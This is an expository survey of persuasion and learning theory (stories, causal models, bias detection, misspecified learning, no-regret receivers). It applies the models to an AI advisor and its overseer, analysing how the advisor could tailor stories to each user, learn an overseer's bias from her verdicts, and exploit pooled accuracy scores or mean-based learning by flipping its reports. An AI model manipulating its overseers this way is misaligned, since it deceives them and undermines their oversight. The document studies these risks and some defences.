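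When a prosecutor and a defence lawyer both interpret the evidence, the judge rules as she would have without it. She acquits everyone, even if a correct reading of the evidence would have settled every case. Competition works much better with a Bayesian judge. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that rival attorneys who choose what information to produce for her end up revealing everything. Their result that the non-Bayesian judge acquits everyone assumes that both lawyers speak before she makes up her mind. If the prosecutor speaks first and she has time to absorb his story, he may shift her belief so far that no later account can bring it back.

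In the startup example, a rival who tells the truth does little to restrain the promoter, who can still raise the investor's forecast to 99 percent. The rival does better with an untrue story that leads to the correct forecast of 57 percent and makes the record 29 times as probable as the truth does. Against that story, the promoter can raise the forecast to only 76 percent. On this theory, honest advisors are less persuasive because they admit that some of the data are noise.

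A persuader also does better if he can tell different people different stories. Suppose a broker wants two investors, Pat and Oscar, to buy a fund that had high returns last year, and each will buy if he thinks the fund is at least 50 percent likely to be good. Pat's prior is 20 percent, and his default gives high returns a probability of 35 percent. Oscar's prior is 40 percent, and his default gives them 64 percent. In private, the broker can persuade each investor with a different story. In public, any story that fits well enough for Oscar to accept must allow bad funds to have high returns at least 40 percent of the time. That story would leave Pat thinking the fund is at most 38 percent likely to be good, so no public story can persuade both investors to buy.

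A chatbot talks to each user separately, so it has the broker's advantage by default. It may also find stories with less effort. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume the persuader can propose any story without effort. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) instead treats producing a persuasive message as a computation, by a person or a machine, whose difficulty helps determine when persuasion happens. A language model could draft many accounts of the same record and keep the one that best suits what the user already believes. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied the theory of stories to language models directly, so how much this would help them persuade is unknown.

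### Stories prepared before the evidence arrives

The promoter can tailor his story because he has seen the record. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina (2024) studies a sender who must speak first, without controlling the evidence or knowing what it will be. He can still supply several stories at once. The receiver adopts whichever best fits what she later sees, so different evidence can lead her to different stories.

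In Aina's example, a politician named Bob wants voters to accept him as the legitimate president whatever result officials report. Voters hear an official account, in which the count is almost always right, and a conspiracy theory, in which officials report Bob as the loser 99 percent of the time if he really won and report a winner at random if he lost. A voter who was 70 percent confident that Bob would win adopts the official account if he is declared the winner and the conspiracy theory if he isn't. Her belief that he really won rises to more than 99 percent in the first case and to 82 percent in the second, whereas a Bayesian's belief couldn't rise after every possible result.

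The same two stories push a voter who started at 30 percent the other way, to below 1 percent after either result. Aina shows that with two states and two possible results, any pair of stories that give the results opposite meanings will raise the beliefs of people whose prior is above some threshold and lower the beliefs of those below it, whichever result occurs. For Bob's two stories, the threshold is about 33 percent.

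The sender is limited because the receiver adopts whichever of his stories best fits the result she sees. Each story gives the possible results probabilities that add up to 1, and the story adopted after a result must give that result at least as high a probability as any other story does. The probabilities that the adopted stories give to their own results must therefore add up to at least 1. If the judge's initial belief in guilt is 0.25, a story that raises it to b can give the result she sees a probability of at most 0.25/b. When an investigation can yield two reports, the prosecutor can raise her belief to 0.5 after either one, since 0.25/0.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 1. He tells her two stories in advance, one in which all the guilty and a third of the innocent get incriminating reports, and one in which the same shares get clear reports. She adopts the first story when she sees an incriminating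 report and the second when she sees a clear one. If ties go the prosecutor's way, she convicts everyone.

If she required a belief of 0.6 to convict, the sum would be 0.83 and he couldn't convince her after both reports. With three possible reports he could raise her belief to 0.75 whichever report came, and with four he could make her certain. Aina shows that, in general, the sender can induce any beliefs if and only if every state's prior probability is at least one divided by the number of possible results. The sender can also induce any beliefs if he can persuade the receiver to expect even one further result that never occurs, because he can assign his stories' spare probability to it.

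A receiver who has her own default explanation of the data is harder to manipulate, and the limit p/F₀ then applies separately to each possible result. Aina shows that a sender who speaks before the data arrive can induce exactly the same beliefs as one who waits for them, so requiring an advisor to submit its explanations in advance does not reduce its influence over such a receiver.

### Causal stories

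Stories often explain data by saying what caused what. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild illness and half a severe one. Mild cases recover 80 percent of the time and severe cases 40 percent, with or without a drug. Doctors give the drug to three quarters of the mild cases and one quarter of the severe ones, so 70 percent of patients who get the drug recover, compared with 50 percent of the rest. An advisor can accurately quote these figures to support the false claim that the drug causes recovery.

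*Causal Persuasion* (2026) studies a sender who offers an incorrect causal model with correct data. Its receiver requires the model to be consistent with the whole distribution of the data, whereas Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver asks only how well it fits the sample she has seen. The stricter test rules out many stories, but not every false one. In the hospital example, she would reject the claim that the drug cures people directly once she noticed that it makes no difference among mild cases or among severe ones. But if the advisor claims that the drug makes the illness mild and mild illness leads to recovery, his account reproduces every figure in the hospital's records. To refute it, she would have to know that doctors assessed severity before they prescribed.

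Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler use causal stories to explain political disagreement. As Aina describes their theory, people favour hopeful narratives, which predict the best outcome while correctly predicting how often each outcome occurs in the long run. In the hospital, the story that the drug cures implies that 70 percent of patients would recover if everyone took it, when the true figure is 60 percent. But once every patient takes the drug, 60 percent of those treated recover, and the story's prediction falls to the true rate. The storyteller is restrained because following his advice changes the data. Rival stories cancel each other out in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, but here several pairs of a story and a policy can coexist, as long as their predicted outcomes are equally good.

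In related work with Heidi Thysen, Eliaz and Spiegler ask how badly a wrong causal model can distort the apparent link between two variables. Such a model can't misstate how often each variable takes each value, but Aina reports that with enough intermediate variables it can make the link look almost perfect. A storyteller can therefore distort the link more with a long chain of plausible steps than with a short one.

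### Control of the dictionary

Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen also model a sender who sends a message with several parts and a "dictionary" that truthfully explains what some of them mean. The receiver uses the parts that the dictionary covers and ignores the rest. She doesn't ask why the sender chose to explain those parts.

A version of the courtroom example shows how much the prosecutor can gain by choosing which test to explain. He runs three tests on each defendant. A guilty defendant fails all three, and an innocent defendant fails exactly one, chosen at random. The prosecutor picks a test the defendant failed and truthfully tells the judge that every guilty defendant fails it, as does one innocent defendant in three. This raises her belief in guilt to 0.5, which is enough to convict. Since every defendant fails at least one test, she convicts everyone. If there were only two tests, and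 innocent defendants failed one of them two thirds of the time, he could convict 75 percent of defendants.

An AI advisor that accurately explains only the findings in its favour would be doing the same thing. Requiring each explanation to be true barely restrains it, but a rival restrains it a great deal. If the defendant is innocent, a defence lawyer only has to explain one test the defendant passed. Guilty defendants never pass a test, so the judge's belief in guilt falls to 0.

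## Models of a sender who must discover the bias

In most of the models so far, the sender knows how the receiver will react to whatever he shows or tells her. A prosecutor who doesn't know may act cautiously, which can protect a biased judge. If he brings her many cases, he can learn her bias from her verdicts, and the protection ends once he does.

Pan and colleagues study a sender who meets the same conservative receiver in T rounds, each with a new state. He can change his signal from round to round, and he sees what she does each time. He knows the prior, her payoffs and that she updates conservatively, but not χ, the weight she gives to the prior. Pan and colleagues measure his regret, which is the total payoff he would have expected if he had known χ from the start minus the total he does expect.

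Their numerical example fits the courtroom. The prior is 0.25, the judge convicts when her belief in guilt is at least 0.60, and she gives the evidence a weight of 0.70, so χ is 0.30. To convince her, the prosecutor needs evidence that makes the correct probability of guilt ν satisfy

0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × ν = 0.60,

which gives ν = 0.75. He can produce such evidence in 0.25/0.75, or one third, of cases. Against a Bayesian judge with the same standard he would succeed in 0.25/0.60, or 42 percent. If he mistakes her for that Bayesian and aims at 0.60, her belief rises only to 0.495 and she acquits everyone. At the outset, then, ignorance can cost him every conviction.

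### What one verdict reveals

A single verdict can show whether a judge's bias is above or below a chosen level. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, design signals for this purpose. To test whether χ is above 0.30, the prosecutor uses evidence that would leave a judge with exactly that χ indifferent, which here means evidence that makes guilt 75 percent likely. If she convicts, her χ is at most 0.30, and if she acquits, it is at least 0.30. A clear report reveals nothing, because every judge acquits on it. He therefore has to wait for an incriminating report, which takes three cases on average. With prior p, conviction threshold q and tested level τ, the expected wait is

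(q − p) / (p × (1 − τ)) + 1.

Chen and colleagues prove that no method settles the question faster, even one that adapts to earlier verdicts. The sender can measure the bias as precisely as he likes by repeating the test at the midpoint of the remaining range.

In some settings, one case is always enough to test whether a receiver's bias exceeds a given level. Suppose a doctor thinks a disease is as likely as not. She treats the patient if she puts the probability at 0.7 or more, discharges the patient at 0.3 or less, and otherwise waits. To test whether her χ is above 0.5, an advisor can use evidence that makes the correct probability either 0.9 or 0.1. A doctor with χ of exactly 0.5 would then estimate 0.7 or 0.3, so after either message she waits if her χ is above 0.5 and otherwise treats or discharges the patient. In other settings, no test can distinguish some levels of bias. The judge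 who convicts at 0.60 acquits even on proof of guilt if her χ is above 0.53, so an advisor can't tell from her verdicts whether her χ is 0.6 or 0.9.

Chen and colleagues want to measure bias so that people can discount the opinions of biased experts, human or AI. A sender who wants to exploit the bias can use the same test, and Pan and colleagues use it in their algorithm.

### Searching from the safe side

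The prosecutor can lose convictions while he is testing. If he aims at 0.80 when 0.75 would be enough, he convicts 31 percent of defendants instead of 33. If he aims at 0.70, he convicts nobody. Searching by midpoints does not account for this asymmetry and can lead to one refusal after another. Each refused test loses him up to one conviction on average, because he has to keep using the unconvincing evidence until it produces an incriminating report. His total regret under that search grows in proportion to log T.

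Pan and colleagues' method approaches the limit from the cautious side:

1. Work out the smallest weight on the evidence with which the judge could be persuaded at all. Here it is 0.35/0.75, or 0.467, so her true weight lies between 0.467 and 1.
2. Starting from the bottom of that range, raise the guessed weight by a fixed step, and use the evidence that would just convince a judge with the guessed weight. Repeat it until an incriminating report comes up.
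3. If she convicts, raise the guess by another step.
4. If she acquits, her weight lies between the last two guesses. Take that as the new range, square the step (0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.0625) and start again from the bottom. Do the same with the remaining range if the guesses reach the top without a refusal.
5. When the range is no wider than 1/T, stop searching and use the evidence that suits the bottom of the range in all remaining cases.

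For the judge whose weight is 0.70, the search goes as follows.

| Step | Tests on which she convicts | Guess at which she acquits | Her weight must lie between | Convictions lost, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.967 | 0.467 and 0.967 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.717 | 0.467 and 0.717 | 1.0 |
| 0.0625 | 3 | 0.717 | 0.654 and 0.717 | 1.4 |
| 0.0039 | 11 | 0.701 | 0.697 and 0.701 | 1.2 |
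| 0.000015 | 187 | 0.700004 | 0.699989 and 0.700004 | 1.3 |

These five passes are enough for 65,536 cases, over which the prosecutor loses about six of the roughly 21,800 convictions he would have won had he known the judge's bias. He loses little in each pass because there is only one refusal and the total loss from the cautious tests stays bounded. If the range has width L, the step is L², so he makes at most about 1/L cautious tests and loses an amount proportional to L on each. Squaring the number of cases, to 4.3 billion, adds one more pass and between 1 and 1.5 lost convictions. Regret therefore grows in proportion to log log T, where T is the number of cases.

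Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that rate, adapting an argument about a seller who sets prices without knowing how much the buyer will pay. A bold test risks a refusal, and a series of cautious tests gives up a little each time, so the sender loses at least some minimum amount at every stage of learning, whichever he chooses.

The prosecutor's ignorance therefore protects the judge only briefly. The first three passes take about 19 cases on average, in which he wins 3 convictions instead of about 6. He could then stop there and convict 32 percent of defendants, compared with 33 percent if he knew her bias. An overseer who consults an advisor a few times may get considerable protection from its ignorance, while one who consults it daily would lose most of that protection within weeks. However, a sender's ignorance can leave a conservative receiver better or worse off,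 so this protection may not be good for her.

### When more is unknown

With more than two actions, the sender has no single limit to search for, because a change in the receiver's bias moves the boundaries between all her actions at once, in different directions. Pan and colleagues' general method first uses the test of Chen and colleagues to narrow the range of possible biases quickly, regardless of the payoff lost in doing so. It then searches cautiously, using only evidence that would work for every bias still in the range. The regret again grows as log log T.

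The prosecutor may not know the prior either, but in the courtroom example this hardly matters because he can search directly over the share of innocent defendants who get the incriminating report. The judge convicts as long as that share is below some limit, which is one in nine for the judge with a weight of 0.70. The prosecutor doesn't need to know which combination of prior and bias produced the limit. Pan and colleagues show that the log log T rate still holds when the prior is unknown. The search doesn't use the formula for the judge's belief, so it should work equally well against the overinferring judge with β = 2, or against anyone else who convicts less readily as the evidence gets weaker.

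In larger problems, the prior and the bias are harder to learn separately because each verdict depends on both the whole prior and the bias. Regret must grow at least as fast as log T, and it is not known whether any method achieves that rate.

### Receivers who mislead the sender

Pan and colleagues' receiver does what seems best in each round without considering what the sender learns from her choice. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a receiver who does consider this. Its example is a platform that sells access to language models by the token. The platform has an internal estimate of whether a request will succeed. It always wants the customer to continue, but the customer wants to continue only if the request will succeed. The customer applies Bayes' rule to his own prior, which may be wrong, and the platform doesn't know that prior.

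Such a receiver may gain by pretending to be biased. Suppose a Bayesian judge convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and the prosecutor doesn't know her prior. Her prior is the correct 0.25, but she acquits on all but the strongest evidence, as though she thought only one defendant in 28 was guilty. If the prosecutor believes this is her prior, he will incriminate only one innocent defendant in 27, and her accuracy will rise from 0.75 to 0.97 in every later case. In the early cases, though, she wrongly acquits some guilty defendants.

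Li and Lin's sender makes pretending unprofitable by reacting late. He records the receiver's action the first time the test message comes up, then keeps the same signal for m more rounds and ignores what the receiver does in them. A receiver who discounts each future round by a factor γ, and whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, can then gain at most

γ^(m+1) / (1 − γ)

from a false answer. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 65 rounds brings this below 0.01. With γ = 0.99 it takes 916 rounds. The receiver may still lie when lying costs him almost nothing, but he is then so close to indifferent that the lie barely distorts the estimate. The number of tests grows with log T and so does the delay after each one, so the regret grows as the square of log T.

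Since the estimate is never exact, the sender also makes each recommendation slightly more convincing than the estimate requires.

The method needs an impatient receiver, because no delay is long enough as γ approaches 1. Li and Lin prove that against a fully patient receiver, every learning method has some case in which the sender's regret grows in proportion to T. They build the case from an auction, with the receiver's prior corresponding to a buyer's private valuation. To get an honest answer, the sender has to leave the receiver some of the benefit, and so loses at least one sixteenth of the sender's maximum payoff per round. Over 1,000 rounds against a patient receiver, the loss is at least 62.5 times the maximum payoff for one round, but the same bound is only about 0.56 when γ is 0.9.

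A receiver who values future information may also follow advice that he would refuse in a single round, because a sender who knows the prior can threaten to reveal nothing more if he disobeys. Li and Lin also measure regret against a sender who can make this threat, and their second algorithm achieves the same rate.

### Receivers who choose with random error

A judge may also hold the right belief and sometimes give the wrong verdict. In the quantal response model, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, people choose better actions more often, but not always. One version has the judge convict with probability

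1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2ν − 1))),

where ν is her belief in guilt, 2ν − 1 is the accuracy she expects to gain by convicting instead of acquitting, and a larger λ means fewer errors. Since the standard investigation leaves her exactly indifferent, a judge like this convicts on only half of its incriminating reports.

Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study when the form of signal that is best against an error-free receiver is still best, or nearly best, against one who makes such errors. They also construct signals for a sender who doesn't know how error-prone the receiver is. The running example suggests why a sender might not need to know this. The table compares the standard investigation with one that incriminates about one in five innocent defendants, which makes the correct probability of guilt after an incriminating report 0.62.

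| How often she convicts when guilt is 60 percent likely | Convictions, standard investigation | Convictions, safer investigation | Convictions, best investigation for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 88 percent (λ = 10) | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 73 percent (λ = 5) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The safer investigation gets at least 80 percent of the best possible result with each judge, and the prosecutor doesn't have to learn anything about the judge first.

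Errors do more damage to a sender who is still searching. Pan and colleagues' method treats each verdict as proof, but the search takes place where the judge is close to indifferent, and errors are most common there. One accidental conviction could lead the prosecutor to settle permanently on evidence that is too weak. To guard against this, he would have to repeat each test many times. Pan and colleagues leave open how much a sender loses when learning from noisy or partly hidden choices.

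### How far a deployed advisor fits

An AI advisor with many users has many rounds, which may differ from one another. Pan and colleagues show that, under some regularity conditions, the log log T rate holds even when the prior and the payoffs change from round to round, as long as the sender knows them each time. That condition is demanding for an advisor that has only a rough idea of what its user wants.

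The rounds also come from different people. Pan and colleagues' result covers one receiver, or a group with the same stable bias. If users differ, one user's refusal reveals little about the next user, and the advisor learns only what share of users each strength of evidence convinces. Chen and colleagues conjecture that their test becomes impossible when the receiver's prior and payoffs are both private. A system that keeps a separate memory for each user avoids part of this problem, and a programmer or doctor who uses it every working day would soon reach 19 cases. Memory also gives the user a reason to mislead the system, which she hardly has when her choices are pooled with everyone else's.

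Whether the advisor sees the decision depends on the product. A coding assistant can record whether the user accepted an edit, but a chatbot that answers a doctor's question may have no record of what she prescribed. The bias must also stay the same during the search, but an overseer who sees how her decisions turn out may change how she treats the advice.

The least realistic assumption is that the receiver understands every new signal as soon as the sender adopts it. In the last pass of the prosecutor's search, successive investigations differ by far less than any judge could notice. An overseer who doesn't notice such changes keeps interpreting each report by the standard she learned earlier. This makes her no safer, because an advisor could weaken the evidence behind its recommendations without having to find out how much weakening she would knowingly accept.

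## Models of a receiver who learns from experience

The overinferring judge is right less often than she would be if she acquitted everyone. She might notice this if she learned after each trial whether the defendant was actually guilty. The receivers described so far never get such feedback. Whether it corrects a bias depends on how the receiver learns from it.

### The closest wrong model

In this invented example, an overseer asks an AI advisor many yes-or-no questions and later learns whether each recommendation was right. Nine in ten questions are routine, and the advisor is right on 95 percent of them. The rest are critical, and it is right on half of those. The overseer assumes that the advisor is equally reliable on all questions, and she correctly applies Bayes' rule to estimate a single accuracy rate.

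Her model is misspecified, because no single rate describes the advisor. Her estimate settles at the overall average,

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905,

and she then gives the advisor 90.5 percent trust in the critical cases, where a coin would do as well.

Statisticians measure how far a model is from the truth by its Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an outcome y really occurs with probability Q(y), and the model gives it probability M(y), the divergence is the sum over all outcomes of

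Q(y) × ln(Q(y) / M(y)).

A model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is zero when the model gets every probability right and positive otherwise. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) explain in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* why a Bayesian's beliefs move towards the model with the smallest divergence. Suppose she is considering only two models. Each new case multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. After t cases, the logarithm of the odds has changed by about t times the difference between the two divergences. Her beliefs therefore converge on the closer model, even if both are wrong. Robert Berk studied this kind of learning in 1966.

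In the illustration, the divergence, averaged over the two kinds of case, is 0.066 for a rate of 90.5 percent and 0.107 for a rate of 80 percent. After 100 cases, the record will typically favour 90.5 percent over 80 percent by about 60 to 1, and more cases only make the overseer surer of the 90.5 percent rate. Her forecast also matches the advisor's overall score, so comparing the two would not alert her.

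She would discover her error quickly if she kept a separate tally for the critical cases. After ten of them, the advisor would typically have been right five times. An advisor with a true accuracy of 90.5 percent would do that badly in fewer than one in 700 sets of ten cases.

An advisor that knew about the pooling could exploit it. Suppose the overseer follows its recommendations as long as she thinks it is at least 90 percent reliable. If one case in ten is critical, an advisor that is right in every routine case and wrong in every critical one is 90 percent reliable overall, so she would follow its wrong recommendation in every critical case. If only one case in a hundred were critical, she would have to demand more than 99 percent reliability to stop following such an advisor.

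### Learning from averages

Jehiel's (2005) *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* models people who learn the way this overseer does. They group the situations in which someone else must act into analogy classes, and they try to learn only the average behaviour in each class. In equilibrium, everyone does what seems best given these averages, and the averages match how people actually behave. The mistake resembles coarse thinking, but it concerns what the receiver learns about another party's behaviour rather than how she reads a single message.

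Learning from averages may be hard to avoid. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, argues that people in complex environments are unlikely to collect enough evidence to correct every conceivable mistake, because they need expectations about so many situations. On this view, they are more likely to rely on coarse aggregate statistics about other people's behaviour.

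An overseer can arrive at the pooled estimate by reading the full record with the wrong model, as in the illustration, or by seeing only the average, for instance because the vendor publishes a single accuracy score. Esponda and Pouzo credit the second account to Philippe Jehiel and Frédéric Koessler, whose *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations* (2008) studies players who respond to an opponent's average strategy within each class. Publishing a score for each kind of case would correct the estimate of an overseer who sees only the average, but it would not help the one in the illustration until she doubted her assumption, because she already has the data.

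### When decisions shape the evidence

In the illustration, the overseer sees the same evidence whatever she believes. Often, though, what a person learns depends on what she does, and what she does depends on what she has learned. Esponda and Pouzo's solution is Berk–Nash equilibrium, which they published in *Econometrica* in 2016. It is a pattern of behaviour that meets two conditions:

1. Each person's behaviour is the best she can do given her beliefs.
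2. Her beliefs include only those models, among the ones she considers possible, that have the smallest divergence from the truth, given how everyone behaves.

Esponda and Pouzo show that if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. This is the usual Nash equilibrium if the truth is among the models the receiver considers and the data can single it out. They also prove that analogy-based expectation equilibrium is a special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium.

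One of their examples comes from a story that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told in 1973. An instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then sees him perform again. The two performances are independent, so her remarks have no effect. She doesn't know that an unusually good or bad performance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and she attributes the change to her remarks. She also dislikes being insincere, and the penalty she feels grows with how far the performance was from average. If that penalty is 1.81 times the distance, she ends up criticising every performance less than one standard deviation above average, which is 84 percent of them. With a correct model, she would criticise half. She believes that praise lowers the next performance by 1.5 standard deviations, and her experience keeps confirming this because she praises only the best performances.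 An overseer who rewrites her instructions to an AI system after every unusually bad answer could similarly credit her rewrites for improvements that would have happened anyway.

A wrong model can still lead to good decisions. Esponda and Pouzo compare two taxpayers who misunderstand a progressive tax. One thinks the schedule is a straight line but gets its slope right around her own income, so she works exactly as much as she should. The other mistakes her average tax rate for the rate on her next dollar, so she works too much.

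Condition 2 also allows her to hold wrong beliefs about actions she never takes, even if her model is correct. For example, an overseer who approves every recommendation never learns what a closer check would have found.

### More data and worse decisions

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study a person who is certain that her ability is higher than it is, and who uses Bayes' rule to learn about something else. In their main example, her average output is

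a + φ − L(e − φ),

where a is her ability, φ is an unknown feature of her circumstances, e is her action, and L is the loss from an action that doesn't match φ. Suppose that a and φ are really 0, that she thinks a is 1, and that each unit of mismatch costs her about k, with k below 1.

If her action is fixed at 0, the best action, her output averages 0. She expected more, so she concludes that φ is worse than she thought, and her estimate falls to −1/(1 + k). This mistake doesn't lower her output, because she can't change her action.

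If she can adjust her action, she lowers it to match her new estimate. Her output falls, which surprises her because she thinks she has improved her choice. She blames φ again and adjusts further. This stops only when the output she expects, 1 + φ, equals the output she gets, −k|φ|, which happens at φ = −1/(1 − k).

| Cost per unit of mismatch (k) | Estimate of φ if her action is fixed | Estimate of φ if she can adjust | Her long-run loss if she can adjust | Long-run loss of a person who thinks a is −1 |
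|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | −0.56 | −5 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | −0.53 | −10 | 9 | 0.47 |

The table shows two of the paper's general findings. The larger the loss from a wrong action, the further an overconfident person ends up from the best action, because she needs a more pessimistic estimate of φ to explain larger losses. An underconfident person never loses more than the amount by which she underrates herself. When she adjusts her action in the wrong direction, the loss makes her less optimistic about φ, which brings her back towards the truth.

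The overconfident person's forecasts of her own output are correct in the long run, so she has no reason to revise them. Her learning goes wrong in this way when the best action rises with one of ability and φ and falls with the other, or hardly depends on ability. If ability and φ affect output only through a combination such as their sum, she learns that combination correctly and ends up choosing the best action.

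Delegation meets the condition for harmful learning. A manager who overrates herself is disappointed by her team's results, concludes that her teammate is weak and delegates less, which makes the results worse. By the same logic, an overseer who overrated her own judgement would come to rely too little on a good AI advisor, and she would be harder for a bad one to persuade. Heidhues and colleagues note that a person may instead overrate a technology. An overseer who was certain that her AI tool was excellent might blame her staff for its failures.

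The theory has some experimental support. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that biased participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and that letting them experiment and gather new information was sometimes counterproductive.

### Learning by keeping score

A receiver can also learn without any model of the advisor. She keeps a tally of how well each response to each message has paid and leans towards the responses that have paid best. Computer scientists judge such learning rules by regret. Over T rounds, let s be the message in a round, a the action she took and v her payoff. Her ordinary regret is the largest value, over all rules d that assign one action to each message, of the sum over rounds of

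v(d(s)) − v(a).

Swap regret allows the replacement to depend on her own action as well, so each term becomes

v(d(s, a)) − v(a).

For example, swap regret counts what the receiver would have gained by refusing in every round where she approved after a favourable report, with her other choices unchanged. A learning rule has no regret of either kind if total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that average regret per round shrinks to zero.

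In the courtroom, ordinary regret is enough to bring back the cap on the prosecutor. A judge who acquits everyone is right 75 percent of the time. Compared with that, each guilty person she convicts adds one correct verdict, and each innocent person she convicts takes one away. If her average regret is δ, the innocent people she convicts can therefore exceed the guilty ones by at most a share δ of all defendants. The guilty make up a quarter of defendants, so she convicts at most

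0.25 + 0.25 + δ = 0.5 + δ

of them. This argument does not depend on how she reads the reports. The overinferring judge convicts 68.3 percent only because she puts up with an average regret of 0.183. If she kept score and acted on it, she would have to convict less often, even if she never understood her bias.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove a more general result for repeated two-player games. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy in advance against an opponent who responds perfectly. In the long run, the player cannot do better than this against a no-regret learner with only two actions. Such a learner can swap her actions in just three ways, by replacing everything with the first action, replacing everything with the second, or exchanging the two. The gain from the exchange is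 the sum of the other two gains, so if the learner's ordinary regret vanishes, her swap regret does too.

### How a third option lets the sender in

A learner with three actions can have no ordinary regret and still be exploitable. The exploitable learning rules include several standard ones, such as multiplicative weights, that Deng and colleagues call mean-based. A mean-based learner almost never takes an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. She therefore relies on her whole history of payoffs, even after conditions have changed.

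Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, turn the example of Deng and colleagues into a persuasion problem. The following version keeps its structure. An overseer decides whether to run, repair or leave idle each of 1,000 machines, half of which are faulty. She gains 0.01 from running a sound machine and loses 1 from running a faulty one. She gains 1 from repairing a faulty machine and loses 1 from repairing a sound one. She gets 0 from leaving any machine idle. The advisor gains 2 when she leaves a faulty machine idle, loses 2 when she leaves a sound one idle, and otherwise gets 0.

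The advisor can't average more than 0 against a Bayesian overseer. She leaves a machine idle only if she thinks it is at least as likely to be sound as faulty, and he expects no gain under that condition. Against a mean-based learner, he reports honestly for the first 500 machines and then reverses the meaning of his reports.

| Machines | Report | Truth | What she does | Her payoff | Advisor's payoff |
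|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | "Sound" | Sound | Runs it | 0.01 | 0 |
| First half | "Faulty" | Faulty | Repairs it | 1 | 0 |
| Second half | "Sound" | Faulty | Leaves it idle | 0 | 2 |
| Second half | "Faulty" | Sound | Repairs it | −1 | 0 |

Each row covers about 250 machines. In the third row, three bad machines wipe out the few points that running had earned after a report of "sound". Repairing would now be right, but the tally for repairing after that report stands at −250 and takes until the end to climb back to 0. Leaving the machine idle looks best throughout because its tally is always 0. The advisor averages 0.5 per machine.

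Her ordinary regret is close to zero, because no fixed response to either report would have earned her more than about 0 over the 1,000 machines. Her swap regret is about 250, which is what she would have earned by repairing every machine she left idle. Low ordinary regret still ensures that she does no worse in the long run than she would without an advisor, because the fixed responses include ignoring the reports, but the advisor's gain is no longer capped.

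### What a receiver without swap regret is guaranteed

Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with no swap regret holds her opponent to the Stackelberg value, however many actions she has. Lin and Chen extend this to persuasion, where the sender knows the state and she doesn't. Their upper bound on the sender's average payoff is

benchmark + C × (swap regret / T),

where the benchmark is what he would get from a Bayesian receiver under full commitment. It holds even if he knows her learning rule and keeps changing his signal.

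In the proof, Lin and Chen treat the message and the action that the receiver's learning rule picks as one richer message. Because her swap regret vanishes, that action is almost the best response to the richer message. Over the whole run, the sender therefore does about as well as he would in a single round against an almost perfectly rational receiver.

The constant C is 2B(1 + 2/p₀)/G, where B is the largest size of the sender's payoff and p₀ is the prior probability of the least likely state. Every action has some belief at which it beats all the others by at least G. In the courtroom C is 18, while counting verdicts gives a factor of 1, so the general formula can be very loose. The formula applies only once average swap regret is below Gp₀/2, which is 0.125 in the courtroom.

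The receiver in this result doesn't need to know the prior, understand the signal or apply Bayes' rule, and the sender doesn't need to commit. Because the receiver chooses her responses without seeing the sender's signal, persuasion and cheap talk are the same game. The dispute over whether a language model is committed therefore doesn't affect the cap.

The sender can also count on nearly the benchmark, but as the receiver's regret shrinks, his guaranteed payoff may approach the benchmark more slowly than his maximum does. His shortfall can be proportional to the square root of her average regret, because a learner who loses δ on average may make mistakes of size √δ a fraction √δ of the time, and each mistake may lose the prosecutor a whole conviction. By Lin and Chen's formulas, an average regret of 0.01 can reduce the conviction rate that a prosecutor with a fixed investigation can count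 on to 37 percent or less, while it raises his maximum only to 51 percent.

A learning rule without swap regret limits what an opponent can gain, but it can also let him find his best strategy sooner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which he can do this in a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the number of actions, while against a mean-based learner he needs exponentially many.

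### What the guarantee asks of an overseer

The guarantee needs many rounds. Learning rules exist whose total swap regret is at most proportional to

(number of actions) × √(number of messages × T),

and for ordinary regret the number of actions also goes under the square root. If the constant of proportionality were 1, a judge with two verdicts and two possible reports would have an average regret of up to 0.2 after 100 cases and 0.02 after 10,000. The cap on convictions would then be 70 percent after 100 cases and 52 percent after 10,000. The prosecutor who was searching for a conservative judge's bias needed only about 19 cases to get most of what he could from her.

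An advisor that writes prose seldom sends the same message twice, so the overseer has to sort its messages into a few kinds before she can keep a tally. Her choice of kinds matters as much as the learning rule. Suppose the overseer in the first illustration can either follow the advisor or check a case herself, which always gives the right answer but lowers her payoff by 0.2. If she keeps a single tally, following earns 0.905 per case and checking earns 0.8, so she has no regret of either kind, even though following earns only 0.5 in the critical cases. The cap still holds, but it is the higher cap for a Bayesian who can't tell critical cases from routine ones.

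Separate tallies would fix this only if critical cases came up often enough. If one case in a thousand is critical, 10,000 cases include about ten. Getting all ten wrong raises her average regret by no more than 0.001 if a critical mistake does the same harm as a routine one. But if one critical mistake does more harm than thousands of routine ones, a small average regret is a poor measure of how safe she is.

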